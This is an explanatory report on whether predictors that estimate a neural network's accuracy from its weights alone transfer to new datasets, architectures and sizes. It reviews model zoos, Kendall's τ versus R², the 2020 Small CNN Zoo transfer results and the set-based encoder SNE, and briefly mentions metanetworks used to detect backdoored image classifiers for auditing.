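# Do predictors of neural network performance that read only the weights transfer to new architectures, datasets and sizes?

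## What a weight-based predictor is and what counts as transfer

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and another number called the bias, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes on the result. Training sets the weights and biases, which together are usually called "the weights". A saved network is little more than a file of these numbers. The smallest networks used in research on weight-based predictors have a few thousand of them, while a large language model has billions.

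Researchers usually measure a network's accuracy by running it on labelled test examples and counting the right answers. A weight-based predictor estimates the accuracy from the network's weights alone, without running the network. Most such predictors are themselves machine-learning models, trained on thousands of networks of known accuracy. A predictor that is a neural network is called a metanetwork, and the network whose weights it takes in is called the input network. Good predictors are very accurate on input networks that closely resemble the ones they were trained on. Transfer, which is harder, means that a predictor still works on networks that were trained on different data, have a different architecture or are much larger.

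*Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues, 2020) explains why the task is possible. For a given architecture, the weights determine the function that the network computes, and that function has one expected accuracy on a given source of data. An exact map from weights to accuracy therefore exists, and the predictor only has to approximate it. But the map depends on the data source. The same weights have quite different accuracies on photographs of animals and photographs of house numbers, and the weight file doesn't specify which source the prediction is for.

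Two practical uses motivate work on weight-based predictors: choosing among trained models and stopping unpromising training runs early. Ma, Dayan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* that public repositories such as Hugging Face hold millions of trained networks. A weight-based predictor would help someone who wants the best of a hundred candidates but may have no suitable test data, or may not want to run them all.

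The other use is auditing, since an auditor may have a model's file without knowing which inputs would expose a fault. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026), in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, tested whether metanetworks could detect backdoors. An attacker plants a backdoor by stamping a trigger on some of the training images and relabelling them, so that the trained network assigns any image with the trigger to a class the attacker chose. For each of three attacks, they trained 200 poisoned image classifiers, each matched to a clean classifier with the same settings and random seed. For every attack, their best metanetwork scored a poisoned network higher than a clean one in at least 99.9% of pairs. However, all the classifiers shared one architecture and one dataset, and the metanetwork had trained on examples of the attack it had to detect.

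Weights are not necessarily a better guide to accuracy than data. Unterthiner and colleagues concede that running a network on some held-out examples would probably be a very strong competitor to their method. Their main motive was scientific. They wanted to learn about training by studying trained weights.

A weight-based predictor has to distinguish between two networks that share a design and training settings if one of them trained badly. The predictors common in architecture search, the automated search for good network designs, use only a network's design and training settings to estimate how well it would perform once trained, so they would give both networks the same estimate.

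### Model zoos and how a predictor learns from them

The examples come from a model zoo, a collection of trained networks with labels such as test accuracy. Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues (2022) describe the standard method in *Model Zoos*. The builder chooses one image dataset and one network design, then trains that design many times with different hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) and random seeds. The zoo stores each trained network as one long vector of weights, together with its measured accuracy. Their release has 27 zoos with 50,360 networks, and it includes millions of stored states because they saved every network after each pass through its training data.

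Fitting the predictor is then ordinary regression. If Wₖ is the weight vector of the k-th network in the zoo and Tₖ is its test accuracy, training adjusts the predictor F to minimize the average of (F(Wₖ) − Tₖ)² over one part of the zoo. The rest of the zoo serves to check the result.

That check is easy to spoil with near-duplicate networks. Two snapshots of one training run, taken a few epochs apart, have nearly the same weights and accuracy, so a predictor trained on one can score well on the other just by recognising it. Schürholt and colleagues therefore keep all snapshots of a run on the same side of the split. Unterthiner and colleagues also used each combination of hyperparameters only once. In an earlier collection that repeated each combination with three seeds, they found that the gap between training and test accuracy varied about a hundred times less among networks differing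 only in seed than across the whole collection. A good score is therefore weak evidence when such networks fall on both sides of the split.

Even with a clean split, the held-out networks have the same dataset, design and range of settings as the examples. This is a serious restriction in practice, because whoever built the zoo had the test data and enough compute to train thousands of networks, and people who want a weight-based predictor usually lack one or the other. Ma and colleagues point out that the largest networks take the most compute to train, so few examples of them exist, and a predictor fitted to small networks would be most useful at the sizes where examples are scarce.

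### Reordering neurons, and the problem of length

Weights are awkward data. Take a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output:

- first hidden neuron: h₁ = max(0, 2x + 1)
- second hidden neuron: h₂ = max(0, −x + 3)
- output: y = 5h₁ − 4h₂

Listing the input weights, the biases and the output weights in order gives the vector (2, −1, 1, 3, 5, −4). Swapping the two hidden neurons, with each one's input weight, bias and output weight moving together, changes the vector to (−1, 2, 3, 1, −4, 5), which differs in all six places. The function stays the same because the order of the terms in a sum does not matter. At x = 1, for example, both versions give 15 − 8 = 7.

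Swapping two neurons in a layer exchanges two rows of one weight matrix and the matching two columns of the next, and leaves the network's output unchanged. This is called permutation symmetry. A layer of n neurons has n! possible orderings. The small image classifiers of Unterthiner and colleagues have 4,970 weights and three layers of 16 filters (a filter is the counterpart of a neuron in an image network), so each classifier has about 10⁴⁰ equivalent orderings. A predictor without this symmetry built in has to learn from examples that its prediction should be the same for all of them. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, judge that encoders that ignore such symmetries often fail to generalise across architectures.

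A more basic obstacle for a plain network fed the flattened vector is that its first layer accepts a fixed number of inputs. Adding a third hidden neuron to the example above lengthens the vector from six numbers to nine, which a predictor built for six cannot accept. The three designs in the zoos of Schürholt and colleagues have under 3,000, about 10,900 and over 11 million weights, so such a predictor fitted to one design cannot take the others as input. Padding the shorter vectors with zeros would let the computation run, but the same position could hold different kinds of parameter, as in the example, where the fifth number would be a bias in one network and an output weight in the other.

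Ma and colleagues note that a whole class of metanetworks with permutation symmetry built into their layers still accepts only one fixed width and depth. Unterthiner and colleagues reduced each layer to 14 summary statistics (the mean, variance and five percentiles of its weights, and the same for its biases), an approach that later papers use as a baseline under the name StatNN. Each layer's summary ignores the order of the neurons and has the same length however wide the layer is. But the full summary grows with depth, from 56 numbers for four layers to 70 for five, so a predictor built on it cannot take a deeper network. Other encoders cut the weights into pieces or treat the network as a graph. They accept inputs of many shapes, but this does not guarantee sensible predictions.

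### Six ways for a network to be unlike the examples

"Does it transfer?" has no single answer, because an input network can depart from the zoo in several ways. Published tests cover six.

- *Another dataset.* The predictor learns from networks trained on CIFAR-10, say, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then has to judge networks trained on SVHN, a set of house-number digits.
- *Another architecture of similar size.* The layers differ in kind or arrangement, while the number of weights stays within the range of the examples.
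- *Greater width.* Each layer has more neurons or channels.
- *Greater depth.* The network has more layers.
- *Greater total size.* The network has more weights than any example. Width and depth both feed into this: a simple network of L layers with d neurons each has roughly L × d² weights, so doubling the depth doubles the total and doubling the width quadruples it.
- *Another pretrained starting model.* Most transformers in public repositories are fine-tuned versions of a few widely shared networks (a transformer is the type of network behind today's language models, also common for images). A predictor may have seen only descendants of certain parents and then meet the descendant of a new one.

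A predictor that passes one of these tests may fail another. Common initialization rules give each weight a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs its neuron has, so a layer with four times as many inputs starts training with weights about half as large. A predictor that has learned to associate small weights with poor training could therefore do well on a new dataset at the original width but underrate wider networks regardless of their accuracy. Another predictor might handle changes in width but fail on new datasets because it relies on a pattern that one particular dataset leaves in the weights. A predictor that transfers to wider networks can also fail on deeper ones because of input length, as explained above. Ma and colleagues, who study transfer to wider networks, state that they do not address depth.

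The tests also need to be built carefully, because the shifts tend to occur together. Pretrained image transformers exist in only a few sizes, each with its own pretraining recipe, so simply testing on larger ones would change both the size and the starting model. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues avoided this by cutting smaller networks out of full-size pretrained ones and using the same eight starting models in every part of their data. One test set has unseen architectures within the size range of the training examples, and another has architectures larger than any of them. Only the architecture and its size change between the parts, so the design is good for isolating size. But neither test set contains an unfamiliar starting model, so good results on them would not show whether a predictor transfers to new starting models.

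A model downloaded from a public repository may well differ from the zoo in four or five of these respects simultaneously.

### Right order, wrong level

Two measures of success recur in this literature, and they can give opposite verdicts on the same predictions.

Kendall's τ measures only how well a predictor ranks networks by accuracy. For every pair of networks, we check whether the predictor puts the more accurate one higher. With C pairs in the right order, D in the wrong order and no ties, τ = (C − D) / (C + D). It ranges from −1 (fully reversed order) to 1 (perfect order), and a random order gives about 0. A τ of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs are in the right order.

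R² looks at the predicted values themselves. It compares the predictor's squared errors with those of a rival that gives every network the same guess, namely the mean true accuracy of the test set:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictor) / (sum of squared errors of the constant guess)

Perfect predictions score 1. Predictions no better than the constant guess score 0, and worse ones score below 0, with no lower limit. On unfamiliar networks, the comparison unfairly favors the constant guess, because that guess is the networks' mean accuracy, which the predictor isn't given.

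Suppose four networks have true accuracies of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86, and a predictor gives 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75. All six pairs are in the right order, so τ = 1. The errors are 0.20, 0.17, 0.14 and 0.11, and their squares sum to 0.1006. Guessing the mean accuracy, 0.83, for every network gives squared errors that sum to 0.0020, so R² = 1 − 0.1006/0.0020, or about −49. The first row below shows this case, and the other two show how much the scores depend on which networks are in the test set.

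| True accuracies | Predictions | τ | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.82, 0.84, 0.86 | 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 | 1 | −49 |
| 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.00, 0.23, 0.46, 0.69 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.10, 0.11, 0.80, 0.81 | 0.11, 0.10, 0.81, 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.999 |

The errors in the second row are identical to those in the first. R² rises from −49 to 0.50 only because the true accuracies are further apart, so the constant guess has larger errors. R² values from different test sets are therefore hard to compare. In the third row, the predictor separates failed networks from successful ones but gets the order wrong within each group, and R² is still almost perfect. In a zoo where many networks never learned anything, a high R² therefore may not mean that the predictor can rank the networks that did.

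τ and R² also diverge in real results, though less dramatically. On a zoo of image transformers that all shared one architecture, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues report that StatNN had a higher τ than one version of their own metanetwork (0.877 against 0.862) but a lower R² (0.811 against 0.872).

Whether a predictor must get the level of accuracy right, or only the order of the networks, depends on its use. Picking the best candidate from a pool or dropping the weakest of several training runs requires only the order. Checking a developer's claim of 85% accuracy or approving models above an accuracy threshold requires the level. In the first row of the table, the true accuracies are an exact linear function of the predictions, so measuring the accuracy of any two of the four networks would be enough to correct the predictions for the other two. But those measurements would require test data,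 which the method was meant to do without.

A high τ can also mislead when the pool is mixed. A predictor could rank the networks within a narrow group and within a wide group perfectly, but score every wide network 0.15 too low. Its τ would be 1 on either group alone, yet someone using it to choose from both groups together could pick a narrow network that is much worse than the best wide one.

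## Ranking small image classifiers trained on a dataset the predictor never saw

Research on transfer between datasets largely starts with the 2020 paper by Unterthiner and colleagues. They found that a predictor fitted to networks trained on one set of images could rank networks trained on another fairly well, with no adjustment and no access to the new images. How strongly this result supports transfer depends on how they made the networks.

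### The Small CNN Zoo

A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters across an image and records how strongly each patch matches. Unterthiner and colleagues trained about 30,000 small CNNs on each of four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), and grayscale versions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They discarded runs with numerical failures and kept 119,981 networks, which make up the Small CNN Zoo. All of them use the 4,970-weight design mentioned earlier, which has three convolutional layers, an averaging step that lets the network take images of any size, and a final layer with one output for each of ten classes.

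Only the training varied. Each network had its own random draw of settings:

- the optimizer, which was either plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or one of two adaptive methods, Adam and RMSProp
- the learning rate, over a hundredfold range
- the penalty on large weights, over a millionfold range
- the dropout rate (the share of activations switched off at random during training), from 0 to 70%
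- the type and variance of the random starting weights
- the activation function, one of two
- the share of the training images used, from 10% to 100%

Each network trained for 86 passes through the data, whether or not it was learning, because the aim was to study training under general conditions.

Ranges this wide produce many failed networks. On MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, the most common accuracy is around 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. On SVHN, the most common accuracy is near 19%, the share of the largest class, so many networks seem to give the same answer for every image. The best networks reached 56% on CIFAR-10 and 78% on SVHN, which is modest by 2020 standards.

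### What the predictors took in

Unterthiner and colleagues tried several inputs, including all 4,970 weights, the weights of a single layer, seven statistics computed over all the weights, and the 56 per-layer statistics of StatNN. They fed these to three kinds of predictor: a linear model with its output mapped to between 0 and 1, a fully connected network, and gradient boosting, which adds up many decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before it. For each dataset, they fitted the predictors on 15,000 networks and held back the rest for a single final test.

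On held-out networks from the same dataset, gradient boosting with per-layer statistics had an R² between 0.984 and 0.993. The type of predictor mattered more than its input. On CIFAR-10, gradient boosting scored 0.970 from the raw weights and 0.941 from just the 14 statistics of the final layer, while the linear model scored 0.727 with all 56 statistics.

### The transfer matrix

For transfer, Unterthiner and colleagues took the four gradient-boosting predictors, one per dataset, and applied each to the networks of all four. They measured the results with Kendall's τ:

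| Predictor fitted on | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| SVHN | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

The columns give the dataset of the networks being ranked. When the predictor was trained on networks from the same dataset, τ averages about 0.91, so roughly 95% of pairs are in the right order. When it was trained on networks from a different dataset, τ averages 0.71, or about 85% of pairs. The worst case is a predictor trained on SVHN networks and tested on MNIST networks, which orders 80% of pairs correctly.

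Similarity between the images doesn't explain which pairs did well. MNIST and SVHN both consist of digits, yet SVHN to MNIST has the lowest score in the table. The highest transfer score is from MNIST to CIFAR-10, which consists of photographs of animals and vehicles. The predictor fitted on MNIST averages 0.77 on the other three datasets, while the one fitted on SVHN averages only 0.66. One possible reason is that accuracies in the MNIST collection are far more spread out, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points against 15 for SVHN (both figures follow from the published R² values and squared errors). The MNIST predictor was therefore fitted on a fuller range of accuracies between failure and success. But the CIFAR-10 accuracies are the least spread out of all, and the predictor fitted on them still did better than the SVHN one, so spread can't fully explain the differences.

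### Why the order survives and the level does not

Most of the MNIST networks are more than 60% accurate, while no CIFAR-10 network exceeds 56%. Weights that indicate successful training therefore correspond to high accuracy on MNIST but middling accuracy on CIFAR-10. A predictor fitted only to MNIST networks cannot learn how hard CIFAR-10 is. Decision trees make predictions close to the range of their training examples, so a tree-based predictor fitted to CIFAR-10 networks must underestimate the accuracy of most MNIST networks.

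When Unterthiner and colleagues plotted predicted against true accuracy, the points shifted off the diagonal. They attributed this to the datasets' different average accuracies, and therefore reported τ. The CIFAR-10 accuracies have a standard deviation of about 12 points, so overestimating every network's accuracy by 12 points would lower R² to about 0 even if the ranking were perfect.

*Hyper-Representations* (2024) later reports the same pattern in zoos whose networks differ only in their random seed. A predictor fitted to MNIST networks clearly preserved the order of SVHN networks, but its estimates were noticeably biased, probably upward, since the MNIST networks were more accurate.

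The ranking carries over because some signs of good and bad training look alike on every dataset. All biases in the zoo start at zero, and Unterthiner and colleagues noticed that the range of the biases in the first and last layers often correlates with accuracy. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with Adam or RMSProp, a threshold of 0.1 on the largest bias in the final layer perfectly separated a strong group from a group near chance. They claim no particular significance for this. Still, biases that have barely moved from zero suggest that training failed, whatever the images were. The weights may also carry traces of the training settings, a shortcut discussed later in the report.

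A predictor can reach a τ near 0.7 without making fine distinctions between networks. If it sorted networks correctly into equal-sized tiers but guessed at random within each tier, its expected τ would be 0.5 with two tiers, 0.67 with three and 0.8 with five. So a predictor that could only tell failed, mediocre and good training runs apart could score close to the average in the matrix. One could check for this by computing τ among the successful networks alone, but the published matrix covers whole collections, including failures.

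Another of their experiments suggests that the predictors respond more to the state of training than to what the network computes. They randomly shuffled the weights within each of the three convolutional layers of 1,000 networks, then ran the predictor that reads raw CIFAR-10 weights on the results. This shuffle scrambles the filters, unlike the harmless reordering of whole neurons described earlier, and would almost certainly reduce a working network to guessing. Yet the predictions moved by only 1.3 percentage points on average when weights and biases were shuffled separately. Such a shuffle doesn't change the per-layer statistics, so StatNN must give the scrambled network the same score as the original. This does no harm as long as every input network comes from ordinary training, as all of those in the zoo did.

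### Other architectures

The largest networks in the 2020 tests were 216 residual networks (ResNets, deep image classifiers with connections that skip over layers). They had 32 layers and came in three widths. Another group had trained them on CIFAR-10 in color, and the best reached 93% test accuracy. Unterthiner and colleagues fitted the predictor on the small grayscale CIFAR-10 networks, using only the 14 statistics of the final layer, which classifiers of any depth have.

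| ResNet width | τ with test accuracy | τ with training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| ×2 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| ×4 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

These scores are better than chance. If the 72 networks at each width were independent, a random ordering would typically score within about 0.08 of zero. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because this collection repeats each combination of settings with three seeds. The predictor is still a poor tool for choosing a model at two of the three widths, where it ranks only about 65% of pairs correctly. Each width was also scored separately, so the results don't show whether the predictor could rank a mixture of widths.

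The right-hand column shows that the predictions follow training accuracy more closely than test accuracy at every width. The difference is largest for the widest networks, which overfit most. The small CNNs barely overfit, so their training and test accuracies are nearly equal, and a predictor fitted to them cannot learn to tell the two apart. Unterthiner and colleagues suspect that the predictor uses training accuracy as a shortcut. Training accuracy would be the wrong quantity for choosing between large networks that have all fitted their training data.

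They also trained 10,000 plain fully connected networks on each of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with hidden layers of 8, 16, 32 or 64 neurons. This time the predictor was a random forest, an average of many decision trees, fitted to the per-layer statistics of one dataset and one width. The table gives τ for the two predictors fitted at width 8:

| Tested on | Fitted on CIFAR-10, width 8 | Fitted on SVHN, width 8 |
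|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, width 8 | 0.924 | 0.489 |
| CIFAR-10, width 16 | 0.757 | 0.513 |
| CIFAR-10, width 32 | 0.651 | 0.500 |
| CIFAR-10, width 64 | 0.555 | 0.482 |
| SVHN, width 8 | 0.582 | 0.905 |
| SVHN, width 16 | 0.614 | 0.805 |
| SVHN, width 32 | 0.607 | 0.715 |
| SVHN, width 64 | 0.574 | 0.627 |

On the same dataset, each doubling of width lowers the predictor's τ by about 0.1 or more. After three doublings, the CIFAR-10 predictor has lost about as much as it loses from a change of dataset. Once the dataset has changed, though, extra width makes hardly any difference. Perhaps either shift alone is enough to stop the predictor from making finer distinctions, so that it can only separate failed runs from successful ones, which would give a τ of about this size. A factor of eight in width is tiny compared with the range of sizes in public repositories, and the steady decline in the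 first four rows suggests that larger jumps would lower τ further.

### Later checks on the same zoo

*dnn predict accuracy*, the notes that Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues released with the data, lists the random seed as 42 for every network in the four collections. In *Hyper-Representations*, Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021) warn that one shared seed might create shortcuts, and they trained five new zoos on MNIST to test this. With a single fixed seed, the networks formed visible clusters by initialization method and activation function, and random seeds dispersed these clusters. In the zoo with five random seeds per combination of settings, a linear predictor had an R² of −0.13 for accuracy when given the raw weights and 0.745 when given per-layer statistics. This is reassuring about the 2020 matrix, which is based on per-layer statistics, but they did not repeat the matrix with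 varied seeds.

Schürholt and colleagues also reused the original four collections to test transfer. Their method trains an encoder, without accuracy labels, to compress weights into a short vector, then fits a linear predictor to that vector. In transfers from MNIST, it predicted test accuracy better than the per-layer statistics did in most comparisons, but only slightly better overall.

Their results were much weaker for the generalization gap, the difference between training and test accuracy. With per-layer statistics, τ for the gap was between 0.28 and 0.48 within a dataset, but 0.15 or lower for ten of the twelve pairs across datasets. Their learned encoding did little better, with scores from about zero to 0.39. The gap is hard to predict in this zoo because the networks overfit so little that many have nearly the same gap. Even so, the result agrees with the one for ResNets. The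 signal that carries over to a new dataset mostly reflects how well a network fitted its training data, and much less how well it generalizes to new images.

The four datasets in the 2020 matrix are all standard benchmarks of small images in ten classes, and none is specialized. In *A Case for Dataset Specific Profiling*, Ockerman, Wu and Stewart (2022) trained four well-known image architectures on eight datasets and compared how the architectures ranked on each. The ranking was identical on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a subset of ImageNet, and differed on MNIST only by a swap of two neighbors. Rankings on four agricultural datasets, with tasks such as spotting diseased plants, were on average 2.68 away from those on the standard benchmarks, on a scale where two random rankings average about 3.0 apart. Four architectures are a very small sample, and the study compared designs rather than weight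 files. Still, the results suggest that rankings carry over more easily between the usual benchmarks than from those benchmarks to specialized data.

Most later papers have instead used the zoo to compare encoders on networks from the same collection the encoders were fitted to. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023) began this practice by reporting τ on the CIFAR-10 and SVHN collections, and *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) still uses both, along with a newer zoo of mixed architectures. StatNN is still a baseline in *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026), and other authors have run it on large vision transformers. Researchers have studied the harder question of unseen datasets on other zoos, using set-based encoders.

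## A set-based encoder tested on unseen datasets and architectures

Andreis, Bedionita and Hwang (2023), in *Set-based Neural Network Encoding*, proposed the Set-based Neural Network Encoder (SNE), a metanetwork that accepts networks of any width and depth. They tested it on networks trained on unseen datasets, and then on networks with unseen architectures. An extended version, *Set-based Neural Network Encoding Without Weight Tying* (Andreis, Bedionita and colleagues, 2024), appeared at NeurIPS.

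### From a weight file to one vector

SNE treats a network as a set of layers, each layer as a set of chunks, and each chunk as a set of weights. It works from the smallest sets up:

1. SNE flattens a layer's weights into one list, adds zeros until the length is a multiple of a fixed chunk size, and cuts the list into chunks. A mask records which entries are padding. Biases get chunks of their own. In a convolutional layer, SNE flattens only the small grid of weights that connects one input channel to one output channel, so two grids never share a chunk.
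2. An attention block turns each weight in a chunk into a longer vector that also depends on the other weights in the chunk.
3. SNE adds two markers to these vectors, one for the type of layer (convolutional or linear) and one for the layer's position in the network. A second attention block then mixes the vectors again.
4. A pooling block compresses the chunk into a single vector.
5. Another attention block and pooling block compress the layer's chunk vectors into one layer vector. SNE adds the position marker again at this stage.
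6. A final pair of blocks compresses the layer vectors into one vector for the whole network, and a small fully connected network predicts the accuracy from it.

An attention block updates each element of a set with a weighted average over all the elements, and it computes the averaging weights from the elements. A pooling block takes one such average for the whole set. Both blocks accept any number of elements.

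For example, the final layer of the architecture in the small CNN zoo has 16 inputs and 10 outputs, so it has 160 weights and 10 biases. Andreis and colleagues used chunks of 32 and vectors of length 64 for image networks.

| Stage | Weights | Biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 10 × 16 | 10 |
| After cutting | 5 chunks of 32, no padding | 1 chunk: 10 biases and 22 zeros |
| After the attention blocks | 5 chunks, each 32 × 64 | 1 chunk, 32 × 64 |
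| After pooling each chunk | 5 × 64 | 1 × 64 |
| After pooling the chunks | 1 × 64 | 1 × 64 |

One more attention and pooling step merges the two remaining vectors into a single layer vector. The other three layers go through the same encoder. They are convolutional, with 3×3 filters, so each of their 528 grids becomes a chunk of 9 weights and 23 zeros.

A deeper network only adds layer vectors to the last set, and a wider one only adds chunks. The encoder can process chunks in parallel or one after another, which also makes memory use easy to control. Andreis and colleagues ran every experiment on a single graphics card with 11 GB of memory. For networks with branches, such as ResNets, they suggest an extra marker for the skip connections but did not test it.

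### A penalty in place of built-in symmetry

Many earlier metanetworks guarantee permutation symmetry by weight tying, which forces certain of the metanetwork's own weights to be equal. The pattern of equal weights depends on the architecture of the input network, so a new architecture needs a new metanetwork. Andreis and colleagues instead train SNE to respect the symmetry. They add a penalty to the training objective:

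total loss = prediction loss + ν × average of ½(F(W) − F(gW))²

Here F is the metanetwork, W is an input network's weights, and gW is the weights of the same network with its hidden neurons reordered. The constant ν sets how much the penalty counts. For the two-neuron network described earlier, the penalty would be zero only if SNE gave the same output for (2, −1, 1, 3, 5, −4) and (−1, 2, 3, 1, −4, 5).

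One test of the penalty used a task unrelated to accuracy. SNE had to predict the frequency of a sine wave from the weights of a small fully connected network fitted to that wave. Its mean squared error was 0.098 with the penalty and 0.156 without it. The best metanetwork with built-in symmetry had an error of 0.209. After training, reordering the neurons changed SNE's output by no more than rounding error.

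The markers and the layered structure mattered far more than the penalty, and without them the error rose to 7.45. The frequencies were drawn evenly from 0.5 to 10 and so have a variance of about 7.5, which means this version did no better than always guessing the mean. All the input networks shared one architecture, so the experiment doesn't show which parts of SNE help with transfer. Andreis and colleagues report that the penalty makes a big difference only for fully connected networks.

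A penalty gives a weaker guarantee than weight tying. Andreis and colleagues cite a theorem that minimizing the penalty makes a model insensitive to reordering, but the theorem relies on linearity assumptions and applies in the limit of infinite training. It also doesn't cover architectures missing from the training zoo. SNE was trained to ignore neuron order only on the architectures in that zoo, so it may fail to do so on a new one.

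One drawback of cutting the weights into fixed-length chunks is that a chunk means different things in different networks. In the example above, every output has 16 incoming weights, so each chunk holds the weights of two outputs. If the layer had 20 inputs, the first chunk would hold all the weights of one output and 12 of the 20 weights of the next. Results on the sine-wave task hint that this matters. The hidden layers in that task have 32 neurons, so chunks of 32 weights line up with single neurons in the middle layer, and that chunk size had the lowest error of the four tried (0.056, against 0.090 to 0.118 for the others). But the differences are not large compared with the spread between runs, and Andreis and colleagues conclude that the chunk size should be chosen based on memory.

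SNE also compresses each layer into a single vector before it combines layers. A hidden neuron's incoming weights belong to one layer and its outgoing weights to the next, so SNE has little chance of matching each neuron's incoming weights with its outgoing ones.

### Unseen datasets

For the first transfer test, Andreis and colleagues repeated the transfer matrix of Unterthiner and colleagues with SNE and four other predictors. The published summary scores average τ over all four test sets, including the one from the training dataset, which makes transfer look better than it was. The table averages the individual scores separately for test sets from the training dataset and from other datasets. Its last row gives the same averages for the original 2020 matrix.

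| Predictor | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network on raw weights | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| StatNN | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Neural functional, hidden neurons only | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Neural functional, all neurons | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| SNE | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Gradient boosting on per-layer statistics (2020) | 0.91 | 0.71 |

SNE transfers better than the other predictors that Andreis and colleagues ran, and it beats their version of StatNN on ten of the twelve pairs of datasets. But it only equals the 2020 result, which came from gradient-boosted decision trees using 56 summary statistics, so on this zoo a much more elaborate encoder brought no visible gain in transfer between datasets. The StatNN that Andreis and colleagues ran did worse than the 2020 predictor, possibly because it fed the statistics to a neural network instead of boosted trees.

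The two neural functionals from *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* show that a good score on familiar data doesn't reliably predict transfer. One correctly treats only the hidden neurons as interchangeable. It has the best average score within a dataset but the second-worst across datasets. The other wrongly treats input and output neurons as interchangeable too, yet it transfers better.

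Andreis and colleagues trained each predictor on all four zoos together and made three-dimensional plots of the vectors it produced for the networks. The neural functionals put each dataset's networks in a separate cluster, while SNE mixed them almost evenly. The researchers suggest that this mixing might explain SNE's lead by making it easier to apply what it learned from one dataset to another. The plots are weak evidence for this, because both neural functionals formed clear clusters but one transferred nearly as well as SNE and the other much worse.

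### Unseen architectures

The second test changed the networks' architecture. One architecture, from the small CNN zoo, has three convolutional layers with 3×3 filters, and 4,970 weights in total. The other also has three convolutional layers, with eight, six and four filters, but the filters are 5×5 in the first two layers and 2×2 in the third. It ends in two linear layers and has 2,464 weights for MNIST and 2,864 for color images.

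It is unclear which design Andreis and colleagues trained on. According to the main text, they trained on the new design and tested on the small CNN zoo, but according to the appendix, they trained on the small CNN zoo and tested on 750 networks of the new design. The main text fits better with their remark that the training networks had the larger filters. One baseline, a graph-based metanetwork, required this because it cannot take filters larger than a maximum fixed before training.

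The other baseline, DeepSets, treats all the weights of a network as one unordered set, with no information about which layer each weight belongs to. StatNN and the neural functionals could not be included because they accept only one architecture. The scores are Kendall's τ, each followed by its reported spread, which was never more than 0.001 for DeepSets.

| Trained on → tested on | DeepSets | Neural graph | SNE |
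|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST | 0.460 | 0.473 ± 0.079 | 0.490 ± 0.027 |
| MNIST → CIFAR-10 | 0.508 | 0.528 ± 0.065 | 0.586 ± 0.036 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 0.546 | 0.502 ± 0.119 | 0.535 ± 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 | 0.507 | 0.463 ± 0.131 | 0.660 ± 0.016 |
| CIFAR-10 → MNIST | 0.459 | 0.352 ± 0.104 | 0.558 ± 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.545 | 0.534 ± 0.123 | 0.581 ± 0.024 |
| SVHN → SVHN | 0.553 | 0.573 ± 0.067 | 0.609 ± 0.039 |
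| SVHN → MNIST | 0.480 | 0.448 ± 0.044 | 0.531 ± 0.039 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.529 | 0.539 ± 0.057 | 0.622 ± 0.057 |

SNE has the highest score in eight of the nine rows, but Andreis and colleagues seem too generous in concluding that it transfers strongly. When SNE trains and tests on the small CNN zoo, its τ is 0.94 for MNIST, 0.93 for CIFAR-10 and 0.86 for SVHN. When the dataset stays the same but the architecture is new, τ drops to 0.49, 0.66 and 0.61. For MNIST, this means the share of pairs of networks ranked in the right order falls from 97% to about 75%.

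Averaged over the nine rows, SNE scores 0.57, DeepSets 0.51 and the neural graph 0.49. A predictor that could only tell the better half of the networks from the worse half would score about 0.5. Whichever dataset it trained on, DeepSets scores 0.46 to 0.48 on MNIST networks, 0.51 to 0.53 on CIFAR-10 networks and about 0.55 on SVHN networks. It therefore probably relies on something very general, such as the overall spread of the weights, which separates failed training runs from successful ones. SNE's use of layer and chunk information adds about 0.065 to the DeepSets score on average.

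SNE does only slightly worse when the dataset changes as well as the architecture. It averages 0.57 in the six rows where both change and 0.59 in the three where the datasets match, and its lowest score is in one of those three. This agrees with what Unterthiner and colleagues found when they changed the dataset and the width together.

The comparison with the neural graph baseline is uncertain. On CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10, SNE leads by 0.197, but the baseline's spread is 0.131. On MNIST → MNIST, the lead of 0.017 is much smaller than the spread. The baseline does well when it trains on suitable examples. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (2024) reports that it reaches a τ of 0.935 on the CIFAR-10 networks of the small CNN zoo and 0.817 on a zoo of mixed architectures, in both cases after training on the same zoo. Its poor and unstable scores here probably reflect training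 on a single design, which doesn't require a metanetwork to learn what different designs have in common.

The two designs are also similar compared with the range of models in public repositories. Both have three convolutional layers and fewer than 5,000 weights. Andreis and colleagues generated the new zoos with the same procedure as Unterthiner and colleagues, so training should fail for much the same reasons in both. A larger change in architecture would probably lower τ further. SNE averages 0.51 when the training and test designs are swapped, so the uncertainty about which design it trained on hardly affects the conclusion.

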